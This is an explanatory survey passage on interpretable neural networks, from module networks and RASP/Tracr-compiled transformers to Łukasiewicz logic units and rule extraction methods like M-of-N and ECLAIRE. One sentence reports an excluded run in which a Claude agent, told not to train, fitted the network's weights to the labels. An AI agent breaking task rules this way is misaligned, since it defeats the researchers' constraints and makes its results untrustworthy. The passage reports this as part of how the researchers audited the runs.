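Neural module networks divide the work differently for each question, whereas a concept bottleneck model uses the same list of concepts for every input. In *Deep Compositional Question Answering with Neural Module Networks*, Andreas, Rohrbach and colleagues (2015) observed that "where is the dog?" and "what color is the dog?" share a step. They trained a set of small networks, called modules, and connected them according to the grammar of each question. *Survey of Recent Advances in Visual Question Answering* (2017) lists five types of module. "Find" marks a region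 of the image, "transform" moves the mark, and "combine" merges two marks. "Describe" answers from the image and the mark, and "measure" uses the mark alone to answer whether something is there or how many there are.

Later versions use other modules. The claim "all the dogs are black" becomes

equal(count(find[dogs]), count(filter[black](find[dogs])))

Suppose the picture shows a black dog and a white one. "Find" should mark both, which gives a count of 2. "Filter" should keep only the black dog, which gives 1. The counts differ, so the claim is false.

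This program is easy to read, but training usually rewards only the final answer, so the modules may divide the work differently. *Obtaining Faithful Interpretations from Compositional Neural Networks* (Subramanian, Bogin and colleagues, 2020) tested this by having people mark the right output of each step for 536 questions about pictures and 215 about text. Modules trained on answers alone did not do the jobs they were named for, even when given the correct programs. A network could still answer correctly when its steps were wrong. For a picture with two dogs, one of them not black, a network correctly answered "false" although "find" had missed one of the dogs. The network had merged finding and filtering into one step. If "find" misses the dog that isn't black and every other module does its job, both counts are 1 and the network wrongly answers "true".

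The design of "count" mattered. A version with access to the image's visual features can do some of the finding and filtering itself, so the earlier modules get little useful feedback. The simplest alternative adds up the probabilities that "filter" assigns to different regions. This leaves finding and filtering to the earlier modules, but it counts overlapping regions twice, and 20 regions that each have a 5% probability of being a dog produce a count of one dog. Subramanian and colleagues also tried an intermediate design, a module with fewer than 300 weights that learns to ignore overlaps and unlikely regions but has no access to the visual features.

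A missing module can also cause trouble. If the task is to find the longest touchdown in a report of a football match, one module should find all the touchdowns and another should pick the longest. Without the second, "find" has to do both jobs. Training "find" and "filter" beforehand on pictures with labelled objects addresses the problem more directly, because the modules get feedback on their own outputs. Together, such changes made the modules much more faithful with little loss of accuracy.

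### New combinations of familiar parts

If each module has learned a separate job, the modules should work in combinations that never occurred in training. *Systematic Generalization* (Bahdanau, Murty and colleagues, 2018) tested this with pictures of scattered letters and digits and questions such as "is there an A left of a B?". The 36 symbols and four relations allow 5,040 questions. In the hardest version, the training questions paired each first symbol with only one second symbol, so training covered 144 questions and the test used the rest.

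Module networks arranged as a tree solved every version. In a tree, one module handles the first symbol, another handles the second, and a third combines their outputs according to the relation. On the hardest version, two general-purpose networks, MAC and FiLM, had error rates of 13.67% and 34.73%. However, 3 of MAC's 15 runs had error rates of only about 0.5%, and in those runs separate parts of MAC had come to focus on the first and second symbols, much as in the tree.

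The researchers chose the tree structure themselves. Connecting the modules in a chain was not enough for the hardest version of the task, and when the choice between a chain and a tree was learned during training, the result was often not the tree. The good results therefore depend on someone knowing how the task divides.

They also depend on what the training pictures show. In *How Modular Should Neural Module Networks Be for Systematic Generalization?* (2021), tree networks answered at least 99.8% of new questions correctly when training limited only which symbols the questions paired. Accuracy fell to between 84% and 88.5% when training instead limited which symbols appeared together in a picture. One likely reason is that all the modules receive the picture from the same image network, which had never processed the new pairs during training. MAC scored 66% on this version and FiLM scored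 77%.

### Language models and mixtures of experts

Concept bottlenecks are harder to apply to language models, because a short list of concepts, such as a text's topic and tone, can't determine the next word. CB-LLM (2025) therefore combines a concept layer with a second path that has no named concepts, according to the survey of interpretable language models by Gao and colleagues. It uses adversarial training to remove information about the concepts from this second path. Typically, one network is trained to predict the concepts from the path, while the main model is trained to make those predictions fail.

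Removing concept information from the unnamed path addresses Koh and colleagues' worry that a side channel could undo a correction. If only the concept layer carries the tone, changing the tone there should change the text. But the removal doesn't limit how much other information the unnamed path carries, as Debot and Marra point out about similar methods for images. Most of what determines the next word probably still passes through that path.

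Labelling concepts also takes a lot of work, and each new subject requires a new list of concepts. Codebook features, another method in the survey, avoid labels by replacing each hidden state with a combination of a few entries from a learned list, but people then have to work out what each entry means. According to the survey, the experiments used fairly small language models and few tasks.

Many large language models already contain separate parts called experts. In these mixture-of-experts models, a small network called a router sends each token to a few experts, and the model combines their outputs. Anyone can record which experts processed a token. But the router and the experts usually train together to predict the next token, so training favors a division into law, medicine and poetry only if it improves the predictions. A division by punctuation or word endings might work just as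 well. Developers often add a penalty for uneven use of the experts, which can split a common category among several experts and group rare ones together.

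## Building networks whose weights are a program or a formula

After training, a module can end up doing something different from what its name describes, as when "find" and "filter" merged into one step. A stricter approach is to allow only weights that translate directly into a line of code or a logical connective, so that anyone can write out the trained network as a program or a formula.

### A programming language for transformers

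Ordinary programming languages include operations that a transformer can't perform. For instance, a transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can't repeat a step until some condition holds. In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) therefore designed RASP, a small language that contains only operations a transformer can perform.

Every variable in RASP is a sequence with one value per token. Some operations calculate a new value at each position from the values already there, which is what an MLP layer does. Two others move information between positions, and together they correspond to an attention head. "Select" compares all pairs of positions and marks those that meet a condition, and "aggregate" averages a variable over the marked positions. This program calculates what share of the tokens so far are the letter x:

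```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

For the text x, a, c, x, the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. In the second line, "indices" are the position numbers, so for each position the line marks that position and all earlier ones. The third line averages is_x over the marked positions, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. OpenAI's sparse transformer used the same kind of average to detect open brackets.

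A RASP program also shows how many layers and heads are enough for a task. Weiss and colleagues trained ordinary transformers of the sizes their programs implied, and on seven of eight tasks the best one was more than 99.5% accurate. With one layer fewer, average accuracy at reversing a sequence fell from 99.9% to 23.1%. Accuracy at sorting barely fell, apparently because the alphabet was so small that the network could count each symbol instead of comparing them. So a trained network does not necessarily solve a task the way the program does.

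### Compiling a program into weights

Tracr (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023), a compiler from Google DeepMind, turns a RASP program into a working transformer without any training. It first represents the program as a graph of operations and lists the values each variable can take. It then translates each operation into an MLP layer or an attention head and puts these in a workable order. Last, it gives every variable its own channels and sets the weights.

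The program above needs 14 channels. Twelve hold the input, including the identity and position of each token, and the other two hold is_x and frac_prevs. An MLP layer works as a lookup table that writes 1 into the is_x channel wherever the token is x. The attention head then averages over the marked positions only. Tracr sets its weights so that a marked position scores 100 and an unmarked one scores 0. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of these scores, so at the third token each of the three marked positions gets almost exactly a third of the attention. A special token at the start of the text scores 50, so the head attends to it only when nothing else is marked.

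Every weight in such a network has a known purpose, but only because someone wrote the program first. Lindner and colleagues propose compiled networks mainly as test cases for interpretability methods, because the right answer is known in advance. They don't expect anyone to compile a full language model. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) used RASP to build such test cases for a method that judges whether two networks share an algorithm. They wrote six programs that decide whether ten numbers are a reordering of 1 to 10, four by sorting and two by counting, and made 100 network variants of each. On a scale from 0 to 1, the method's similarity score averaged 0.43 among the sorting programs and 0.01 between the sorting and counting programs.

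Even light training can make a compiled network's weights stop matching its program. Lindner and colleagues compressed compiled networks into fewer channels by training a single matrix and freezing all other weights. The network for counting x's worked as well with 6 channels as with 14. A sorting network stayed almost perfectly accurate, but its layers no longer produced the values in the program, even though the loss penalised any difference from the original at every layer. The original used a separate channel for each place a number might move to, whereas the compressed network seemed to store the place as one number.

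### Training a network that converts back into code

*Learning Transformer Programs* (Friedman, Wettig and Chen, 2023) learns the program through training, using networks whose weights are restricted to those that correspond to code in the style of RASP. These networks are called Transformer Programs. Each variable has its own channels, as in Tracr. An attention head is limited to one variable for its queries, one for its keys and one for its values. A table pairs each query value with one key value, and the head copies from the nearest token whose key matches. Other heads count the matches instead. An MLP layer reads two variables and acts as a lookup table.

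All of these are choices between alternatives, but training needs quantities that it can change in small steps. During training, each choice is therefore a mixture. If option i has score sᵢ, its share of the mixture is

e^(sᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ e^(sⱼ/τ)

where τ is called the temperature, and training also adds random noise to the scores. With scores of 1 and 0 and no noise, the shares are 58% and 42% at a temperature of 3. At 0.01, the first option has practically everything. Training lowers the temperature step by step, then keeps only the top option for each choice and prints the network as Python code. The last step of the network stays numerical: it adds up learned scores for each possible answer and picks the highest.

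The method got more than 99% of outputs right on five of seven short algorithmic tasks, such as reversing or sorting up to eight symbols. It also learned to label the names of people, places and organisations in news articles, with an F1 score of 76.1, compared with 70.5 for a standard transformer and 66.2 for giving each word its most common label. But standard transformers did better on most of the algorithmic tasks, and the gap grew to over 50 percentage points with longer inputs and more symbols.

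The code is also unlike what a programmer would write. One sorting program is about 300 lines long. One of its attention heads checks for a 1 when the program is filling an early position and for a 4 when it is filling a later one, and finding that digit makes it a more likely output. The program sorts the list by combining many such adjustments.

### What the code reveals about errors

Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026), in *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, trained 240 of these networks per task and scored them in two ways. The first score, also used in the original tests, is the share of individual output positions that are correct. The second is the share of answers in which every position is correct. The table gives the best network for six of their nine tasks.

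| Task | Positions right | Whole answers right |
|---|---|---|
| Count how often each symbol occurs | 100% | 100% |
| Sort | 100% | 100% |
| Reverse | 99.96% | 99.79% |
| Rank symbols by frequency | 82.89% | 16.45% |
| Add two numbers | 75.12% | 2.73% |
| Add, with letters marking the digits | 91.52% | 39.66% |

A program could score 100% on a test set and still make mistakes. One that counted symbols answered 6 at every position when given seven copies of the digit 4. The cause was easy to find in the code. An attention head counted seven correctly, but the list of possible answers stopped at 6 because no training example had needed a 7. Lee and colleagues added examples with larger counts and trained five new networks, each of which gave the right answer on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols. Few neural networks have such a guarantee, but checking every input is practical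 only when inputs are this short.

The ranking programs were much harder to understand. They have over 2,000 lines and 96 attention heads and MLPs. For the input 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4, one program should have returned 4, 3, 1 but returned 4, 4, 1. In the second position, 3 scored slightly higher than 4 (15.89 to 15.80) before the program took account of the number of 4s. That count was correct, but the learned weights for it subtracted 8.58 from the score for 3 and only 1.45 from the score for 4. Lee and colleagues could explain individual errors in this way but could not recover the overall method, even though they could read every line.

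Training is also an obstacle, because a solution that works as a mixture can fail when the choices become discrete. At one point in training, a network for addition got 90.5% of whole answers right, but the program extracted from it then got only 14.2%. Further training at lower temperatures raised the program's accuracy to only 56.1%. Lee and colleagues also wrote correct programs by hand, which shows that the permitted weights can express addition. With a different mix of training examples and some other changes, their best addition network reached 76.3%.

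### Units that are logical connectives

The same idea works for logic. KBANN's AND and OR units only approximate their rules, and training can move them away from those rules. A Łukasiewicz network restricts its weights so that each unit is a connective exactly. It is named after Jan Łukasiewicz, whose logic allows any truth value from 0 (false) to 1 (true):

not x = 1 − x

x and y = max(0, x + y − 1)

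x or y = min(1, x + y)

These agree with ordinary logic when the values are 0 and 1. If two statements each have the value 0.5, joining them with "and" gives 0 and joining them with "or" gives 1.

The units use the activation function ψ(z) = min(1, max(0, z)), which is a ReLU with a ceiling at 1. *Łukasiewicz Neural Networks Extended* (Leandro, 2026) gives a rule for reading a unit as a logical formula. Suppose p of the unit's inputs have a weight of 1, n have a weight of −1, and the rest have a weight of 0. If the bias is 1 − p, the unit computes the "and" of the inputs with nonzero weights, with "not" in front of those whose weight is −1. If the bias is n, it computes the "or" of the same terms. For example, ψ(x − y) is "x and not y", while ψ(x − y + 1) is "x or not y".

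Leandro compares three ways of getting training to end on such weights:

- The first fits the data with an algorithm that uses information about curvature as well as slope, then pulls each weight towards the nearest whole number. It works only if the fit already lies close to whole numbers.
- The second keeps a decimal copy of each weight but runs the network with a rounded one: 1 if the copy is above 1/3, −1 if it is below −1/3, and 0 otherwise. Training adjusts the copy as if no rounding had taken place.
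- The third adds the penalty λ₁·Σ|w| + λ₂·Σw²(1 − w²) late in training. Between −1 and 1, the second term is zero only at −1, 0 and 1, and the first favours 0.

Whole-number weights don't guarantee a readable unit, because the bias can still be wrong. For example, ψ(x + y + z − 1) is neither "and" nor "or", which need biases of −2 and 0 when there are three positive weights. With true-or-false inputs, it outputs true when at least two of the three are true. Leandro's method splits such a unit into pairs of simpler ones whose biases add up to the original bias. The candidates here include "(x or y) and z" and "(x and y) or z". The method scores each candidate by e^(−d), where d is the average difference from the original unit, and keeps the best. Both candidates above differ from the original unit in one of the eight true-or-false cases, so they score 0.88. The extracted formula then only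 approximates the network.

Across six datasets, Leandro obtained only one formula that described its network exactly, without such approximation. It was for MONK-3, an artificial problem about classifying robots, and amounts to "not (body shape or jacket colour)", where each name stands for one particular shape or colour. The formula is right on 97.2% of the 432 test cases. The 12 errors come from a second clause in the standard definition of MONK-3, about robots with a green jacket and a sword, which the formula omits. Leandro instead attributes them to noise in the data.

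Typical results are much weaker. The method that found this formula averaged 71.4% over ten runs on MONK-3. On heart disease data, the three methods averaged between 57% and 61%, about the same as calling every patient healthy. Leandro also presents a heart disease formula with 85% accuracy. It uses five of the 22 inputs and predicts disease unless one of two sets of reassuring signs is present. The penalty method produced this formula, but all ten of its runs in the main comparison scored 60%, so the formula seems to come from a separate and unusually lucky run.

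### Weights written by a language model

Discrete weights are awkward to search for by small steps and slow to write by hand. In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write code to set them. The agent received a Python file that defines a small transformer, with an empty function for setting its weights. It filled in the function, saw the network's score on 200 examples, and revised the code, usually 30 to 50 times. The agent could change the network's design and add lookup tables, but it could not use any kind of training or calculate the answer outside the network.

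Mehta and colleagues enforced the rules partly by checking runs afterwards. Another agent read the logs, and the team reran the code on altered data to see whether the weights changed. They excluded one run with Claude Sonnet 5.5 in which the agent had fitted the weights to the labels.

They ran each agent twice on each of 13 algorithmic tasks, including multiplication, sorting and rewriting dates. The test had 2,000 unseen examples per task.

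| Agent | Algorithmic runs with 100% on unseen examples | Median size of smallest perfect network | Question classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 26 of 26 | 166 weights | 87.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 25 of 26 | 41,600 weights | 86.6% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 25 of 26 | 100,000 weights | 71.1% |

Here "perfect" means 100% on the 200 examples the agent could see. Opus usually had an accurate network within the first tenth of its attempts and spent the rest making it smaller. The weight counts make these networks look somewhat simpler than they are, because much of the computation depends on their unusual design. The multiplication network, for example, stores whole numbers of up to about ten billion in single channels and fails with 32-bit numbers.

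One network finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers with Euclid's ancient method. Any number that divides both A and B also divides their difference, so one can replace the pair (A, B) with (|A − B|, min(A, B)) without changing the answer. Starting from 84 and 36, the pairs are (48, 36), (12, 36), (24, 12), (12, 12), (0, 12) and (12, 0), and the answer is 12. Three ReLU units are enough for one step:

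new A = σ(A − B) + σ(B − A)

new B = σ(B) − σ(B − A)

The agent's network repeats a block of three units 1,000 times. This is just enough for three-digit inputs, since 999 and 1 take exactly 1,000 steps to reach (1, 0). A later version is more compact because it can subtract large multiples of B at once.

Language tasks have no such algorithm to copy. Opus scored well above the baseline of always giving the most common answer on three tasks: sorting questions into six types, judging whether a film review is positive, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. It scored below that baseline on a fourth, detecting paraphrases. Its sentiment network looks for 1,515 word patterns that the agent wrote by hand. The network follows a rule that people can read and use to see where it will fail: if an attention head finds a word like "not" before a positive pattern, the network counts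 that pattern as negative evidence.

### Rebuilding a network from a description

Mehta and colleagues tested whether the networks were understandable by having Opus describe the best one for each task in at most 200 words. A fresh session then rebuilt the network from only the description and the task, twice per task. All the rebuilt algorithmic networks scored 100%, but networks from a control session that had no description did too, so these scores can't be used to judge the descriptions.

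Size is more informative. The rebuilt algorithmic networks had on average 1.74 times as many weights as the originals, compared with 2,043 times for the controls. On the language tasks, the rebuilt networks lost about 1.4 percentage points of accuracy, and their errors had a correlation of 0.74 with the originals' errors, compared with 0.51 for the controls. The descriptions evidently convey a good deal about how the networks work. However, the reader was the same language model that wrote the networks, and a person might find the descriptions harder to follow, since the one for multiplication, for example, uses terms such as "tropical decoder" and "huge zero-valued sink key".

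### Predicting activity in the brain

Mehta and colleagues also used agents to model the visual cortex, where the right answer is unknown. The data were brain scans of five people looking at 25,052 photographs. An agent running Gemini 4 Carbon wrote code that turns a photograph into up to 10,000 numerical features, such as the strength of edges or the curvature of outlines. A standard statistical fit then predicted the activity at each point in the brain from a weighted sum of these features, so the final weights were learned from data rather than written by the agent.

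After 600 attempts, the program had 865 lines and 9,996 features from 14 kinds of computation. The team tested it on four people from a different dataset, measuring the correlation between predicted and actual responses. The baseline is the best of seven older models with readable features, and AlexNet is an image network from 2012 trained in the ordinary way.

| Brain region | Agent's program | Best readable baseline | AlexNet |
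|---|---|---|---|
| Early visual areas | 0.443 | 0.400 | about the same as the program |
| Higher (ventral) visual areas | 0.317 | 0.256 | 0.391 |

Short descriptions worked less well for this program. It scored 0.488 on the original dataset, while versions rebuilt from a 185-word summary averaged 0.451. A standard model of edge detection scored 0.430, so the rebuilt versions kept only about a third of the program's improvement over that model.

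Being able to read the features also isn't enough to know which ones matter. The curvature of outlines accounted for 15% of the prediction in a brain area that responds to faces. But when the team removed the curvature features and refitted the weights, the variance explained fell by only 0.8%, because other features carried nearly the same information. Mehta and colleagues therefore warn against treating the program as a description of the brain's mechanism.

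Their most convincing example of the value of readable features came by accident, when the score of a model of brain activity during storytelling jumped from 0.067 to 0.104. A model based on GPT-2 XL, a language model from 2019, had scored 0.079. The new features recorded only how far into the story each word came. In almost every scan, brain signals started unusually high and ended unusually low, whatever the story was about, and the program had learned to use this pattern. With an ordinary network, the team might have reported the jump as progress.

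The approach depends on what the agent already knows. Mehta and colleagues found that the agent combined familiar algorithms and textbook models of vision but did not invent new kinds of computation. The programs are also shallow. They have one or two stages of processing in parallel, while a trained network has many in sequence. Nobody has yet shown how to write a deep hierarchy of features without training, which probably explains why AlexNet still does better in the higher visual areas.

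## Extracting rules from individual units

Most developers train networks without constraining the weights to be readable, so anyone who wants to understand one of these networks has to work from the weights that training produced. The oldest way to do this is to translate the network into if-then rules. In *Rule-Extraction Methods from Feedforward Neural Networks*, El Mekkaoui, Benabbou and Berrado (2023) counted 81 such methods, the first from 1988, and found that most suit only networks with few layers.

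In 1995 Robert Andrews, Joachim Diederich and Alan Tickle sorted rule-extraction methods by how much of the network they examine, and researchers still use their categories. A decompositional method writes rules for each hidden and output unit, then combines them into rules that relate the network's inputs to its output. A pedagogical method only queries the network and learns rules from its answers, as TREPAN does by growing a decision tree. An eclectic method combines the two approaches, examining the units but writing rules directly from inputs to outputs. The boundaries are loose enough that El Mekkaoui and colleagues class an algorithm called M-of-N as decompositional, while Espinosa Zarlenga, Shams and Jamnik (2021), in *Efficient Decompositional Rule Extraction for Deep Neural Networks*, class it as eclectic.

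Extracting rules from individual units is attractive because the rules might describe the network's computation as well as its answers. Whether they do depends on how closely each rule matches its unit's behavior.

### Listing every combination that switches a unit on

The simplest decompositional method, Subset, treats each unit as either on or off. It looks for combinations of inputs whose weights add up to more than the unit's threshold and turns each combination into a rule.

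Towell and colleagues give an example of a unit with seven yes-or-no inputs and a threshold of 10. Three inputs are strong, with weights of 6.2, 6.0 and 6.0, and four are weak, with weights of 3.5, 3.3, 3.3 and 3.1. Subset first tests each input on its own, and none reaches the threshold, so it moves on to pairs. Any two strong inputs give at least 12.0, which makes three rules, but a strong and a weak input give at most 9.7. Among the triples, one strong input and any two weak ones give at least 12.4, which makes 18 more rules. The three largest weak weights also exceed the threshold, with a total of 10.1. Every larger combination that works contains one of these, so there are 22 rules in all.

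If some weights are negative, a rule may also have to state which inputs must be absent. Subset would produce the three rules given in the first section for Craven and Shavlik's network, which has weights of 6, 4, 4, 0 and −4. In that network, x₁ and x₂ together give 10, just above the threshold of 9, so a rule containing both must either require x₅ to be absent or include x₃ to offset x₅'s weight of −4.

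A unit with n yes-or-no inputs has 2ⁿ input combinations to consider. Seven inputs give only 128, but a unit in KBANN's promoter network receives a DNA sequence of 57 letters, which allows 4⁵⁷ combinations, or about 2 × 10³⁴. The list of rules can also become too long to read. A unit that activates when any 10 of its 20 equally weighted inputs are on has 184,756 rules, all of the same length and equally important.

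Practical versions of Subset limit the number of conditions in a rule or consider only combinations that occur in the data. According to Towell and Shavlik, the rules these shortcuts produce are less accurate and tend to be repetitive and hard to interpret.

### The M-of-N algorithm

Towell and Shavlik noticed that many of Subset's long lists had a short description, such as "at least 10 of these 20". Their M-of-N algorithm looks for such descriptions directly:

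1. For each hidden and output unit, group the incoming weights by size, and stop merging groups when no two are closer than 0.25.
2. Replace each weight with the average of its group.
3. Drop any group that never affects whether the unit switches on.
4. Keep the weights fixed and retrain the biases.
5. Write one rule per unit, which counts the true inputs in each group, multiplies each count by the group's weight, and compares the total with the threshold.
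6. Where possible, rewrite the rule without weights, as "at least M of these N".

Another of their examples shows the third step. A unit with a threshold of 10.9 has three weights near 6.1, on inputs A, C and F, and four near 1.1. Two strong inputs alone give 12.2, while one strong input and all four weak ones give only 10.5. The weak inputs therefore never change the outcome, and the rule is "at least 2 of A, C and F". Most units are less clear-cut, so the program also goes through the training examples and drops any group that doesn't change the unit's output on any of them. A dropped group might still matter for an input missing from the training data.

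For the unit with seven inputs, the algorithm gives

6.1·(number of strong inputs) + 3.2·(number of weak inputs) > 10

(The average of the four weak weights is actually 3.3, but this makes no difference to the outcome.) Three M-of-N rules express the same thing:

- at least 2 of the 3 strong inputs
- at least 1 of the 3 strong inputs and at least 2 of the 4 weak ones
- all 4 weak inputs

These three rules replace 22 separate ones (3 + 18 + 1). In practice, the program keeps the weighted form when more than one group matters, so the user would see the formula and have to work out the three rules from it.

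Averaging changes the unit's output for only one of the 128 possible inputs. When only the weak inputs with weights 3.5, 3.3 and 3.3 are present, their sum is 10.1 and the original unit switches on. After averaging, the sum is 9.6 and the unit stays off. Retraining the threshold can't repair this, because all four sets of three weak inputs now have the same sum. Lowering the threshold enough to switch the unit on for this set would also switch it on for the other three, which should leave it off.

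One error in 128 is acceptable for a much shorter description. The algorithm is also fast enough for units with hundreds of inputs, because its running time grows polynomially with the number of inputs, while Subset's grows exponentially.

### Results on DNA

Towell and Shavlik tested M-of-N on KBANN networks trained to recognise promoters or find splice junctions, the boundaries of the DNA segments that cells cut out. Their initial rules correctly classified 50% of the promoter examples and 61% of the splice-junction examples. Towell and Shavlik split the data into ten parts, tested on each part in turn, and repeated the procedure eleven times.

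On unseen examples, the M-of-N rules were at least as accurate as the networks they came from. Subset's rules were significantly less accurate than the networks on both tasks. In earlier tests, the M-of-N rules were significantly more accurate than the networks. This difference shrank when Towell and Shavlik changed the training to reduce overfitting, which improved the networks but hardly affected the rules. Averaging the weights had probably removed details that the networks had memorised from their training examples.

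Neither of these 1991 papers reports fidelity, and equal accuracy doesn't determine it. If a network and its rules each misclassify 5% of sequences, they might agree on every sequence or disagree on as many as 10%. Where the rules were more accurate than the network, their fidelity must have been below 100%.

The promoter network had about 3,000 links. M-of-N reduced it to nine rules, compared with the 14 that Towell and Shavlik had put in. Some of the nine are plain patterns of letters, but others still include numerical weights. One rule for the minus-35 region adds 4.0 for each letter that matches TTGAT at the right position, adds 1.5 or 0.5 for certain substitutes, subtracts 1.5 for others, and requires a total above 10. Three matching letters are therefore enough unless both of the other positions hold a penalised letter. A biologist could check this rule, but not quickly, and Towell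 and Shavlik call the rules "somewhat murky".

The splice-junction network offers a check on whether the rules are stable. Towell and colleagues extracted four rules, averaging five conditions each, from its extra hidden units, which had started with small random weights. Of the 20 conditions, 14 also appeared in at least six of the nine other networks from the same test. Any two of these networks shared 89% of their training examples, so this is only moderate evidence that the conditions reflect the biology.

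### When units are not switches

The M-of-N algorithm assumes that every unit is nearly on or nearly off. Suppose a unit should compute "A and B", with weights of 4 from hidden units A and B and a threshold of 6. If A and B both have the value 0.7, the sum is 5.6 and the unit stays off, although it should be on if any value above 0.5 counts as on. With a threshold of 2, the unit should compute "A or B". If both have the value 0.3, the sum is 2.4 and the unit switches on, although neither A nor B counts as on. Each additional layer creates more chances for such errors.

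KBANN's units start out close to on or off because their initial weights are large, and Towell and Shavlik found that they stay that way. The extra units in the splice-junction network were not always close to on or off, so Towell and colleagues sometimes had to steepen those units' S-shaped curves during training until intermediate values became rare.

If the second assumption fails and a unit no longer matches its name, the rules become misleading without losing fidelity, because they depend on the weights, not the names. In a KBANN network, the reader can at least check a name such as minus-10, because the rules for that unit list the letters it responds to.

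A unit that starts with random weights may learn to detect either a signal or its absence, and which one is arbitrary. Because the S-shaped curve satisfies σ(−z) = 1 − σ(z), reversing the signs of all of a unit's weights leaves the network's output unchanged, provided the biases in the next layer change to match. Units that detect an absence give rules full of double negatives, so Towell and colleagues reversed them before extracting rules.

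The algorithm also needs weights that fall into a few groups. KBANN gives its important links the same starting weight, but ordinary training doesn't bunch weights together, which is another reason M-of-N doesn't suit other networks.

### Merging rules through many layers

DeepRED, from 2016, drops the assumption that each unit has only two states. It records the units' values on the training examples and learns decision trees from them, and a tree can divide a unit's range at several points. González, Loza Mencía and Fürnkranz (2017), in *Re-Training Deep Neural Networks to Facilitate Boolean Concept Extraction*, illustrate it with a network that computes "x₁ or x₂". Its hidden units take values between −1 and 1:

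| x₁ | x₂ | h₁ | h₂ | h₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | no |
| 0 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | −0.9 | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | −0.9 | yes |

The first tree predicts the answer from the hidden units and gives "yes if h₂ ≤ 0 or h₁ > 0". Two more trees express these conditions in terms of the inputs: h₂ ≤ 0 when x₂ holds without x₁, and h₁ > 0 when x₁ holds. Substituting these rules into the first gives "yes if x₂ holds without x₁, or if x₁ holds", which simplifies to "x₁ or x₂". The intermediate rules also show what each hidden unit contributes.

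In deeper networks, substitution can produce a huge number of rules. Suppose a rule has three conditions on hidden units, and each condition needs four rules in terms of the layer below. Every choice of one rule per condition gives a new rule, so there are 4³ = 64. If each of the four rules has three conditions, each new rule has nine. Going down one more layer turns each of the 64 into 4⁹ rules, almost 17 million in total. Deleting contradictory and redundant rules helps, but the worst case still grows exponentially with depth. A later version, REM-D, merges rules as soon as it finds them and uses a better tree algorithm, but it has the same problem.

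ECLAIRE, the method of Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, replaces a whole rule at once. For each hidden layer, it learns rules that predict the network's answer from the units' values. For each rule, it then marks the training examples that satisfy the rule and learns a tree that predicts these marks from the inputs. A rule with three conditions might become four rules this way, whereas DeepRED would produce 64 if it replaced each condition with four rules. The rules from all the layers then vote on the answer.

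The table gives each method's fidelity and average number of rules on six tasks. The DeepRED column is for a version that uses REM-D's better tree algorithm. The last column is for a pedagogical method, a decision tree trained only on the network's outputs and then converted into rules.

| Task | DeepRED | REM-D | ECLAIRE | Tree from answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XOR (artificial) | 88.1%, 9,150 | 88.2%, 3,337 | 91.4%, 87 | 53.0%, 1 |
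| Breast cancer, first task | 92.3%, 4,141 | 92.3%, 1,573 | 94.7%, 48 | 93.0%, 22 |
| Breast cancer, second task | 89.3%, 599 | 89.4%, 71 | 89.4%, 30 | 89.3%, 13 |
| MAGIC (particle physics) | 81.0%, 5,143 | 81.1%, 3,617 | 87.4%, 396 | 85.4%, 58 |
| MiniBooNE (particle physics) | 86.4%, 263 | 87.3%, 1,183 | 94.6%, 1,485 | 94.1%, 151 |
| Recognising letters | 4.1%, 16,203 | 4.0%, 13,144 | 55.7%, 1,219 | 60.3%, 468 |

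ECLAIRE is clearly the best of the three methods that examine the network's internals. On the last three tasks, DeepRED and REM-D had to simplify their trees drastically to finish within six hours. On the task with 26 letters, their fidelity was 4%, about what random guessing would achieve. The number of rules they extract also varies widely between runs. On the XOR task, DeepRED's rule count had a standard deviation of 16,010 over five runs, compared with 16 for ECLAIRE. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues argue that this happens because small differences between trees multiply when DeepRED and REM-D merge their rules. An earlier explanation was that some random starting weights lead to networks that are harder to interpret, but ECLAIRE's rule count stayed steady even though it also worked from a newly trained network in each run, which supports the newer explanation.

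All three methods look weaker when compared with the plain tree in the last column. Except on the XOR task, ECLAIRE's fidelity is at most two percentage points higher than the tree's, and it needs two to ten times as many rules. On the letters it does worse than the tree. Adding the inputs to the layers it learns from raised its fidelity to 64.7%, but with 1,842 rules. On the second breast cancer task, 91.3% of the cases belong to one class, and none of the four rule sets is as accurate as always predicting that class.

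The case for looking inside the network thus depends largely on the XOR task. The task has ten inputs between 0 and 1, and the answer is yes when exactly one of the first two is above 0.5. A decision tree splits the examples on one input at a time, but splitting on either of those two alone leaves yes and no equally common on both sides, so neither split helps. Some layers of the trained network have already combined the two inputs, and ECLAIRE can use the result.

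Even there, ECLAIRE's 87 rules match the network less closely than four rules would. Those four, one for each combination of high and low values of the first two inputs, describe the task perfectly. The network was right on 96.6% of the test examples, so the four rules agree with it 96.6% of the time, compared with 91.4% for ECLAIRE's.

ECLAIRE also gives up part of what DeepRED was meant to provide. Its final rules refer only to inputs, so a user can't tell from them what any hidden unit does. It also combines rules from separate layers by a vote, which is not how the network reaches its answer.

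### Retraining a network to make extraction easier

González and colleagues kept DeepRED's intermediate rules and changed the network instead. They removed connections one at a time, retrained after each removal, and restored the connection if accuracy fell by more than 1%. In some networks they first added a penalty that pushed the units' values towards −1 or 1.

They tested this on 20 logical functions of six to 14 inputs, using networks that computed the functions perfectly. One function was

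(x₁ and x₃ and x₅) or (x₂ and not x₀ and not x₃ and not x₄ and not x₅)

In the original network, the rules extracted for the first hidden layer contained 35 conditions on the inputs, many of them irrelevant. After both kinds of retraining, the rules contained only eight conditions. One unit stood for "x₁ and x₃", another for "x₅", a third for "x₂ and not x₃", and a fourth for "not x₀ and not x₄". Substituting these into the rules for the later layers exactly recovers the original function.

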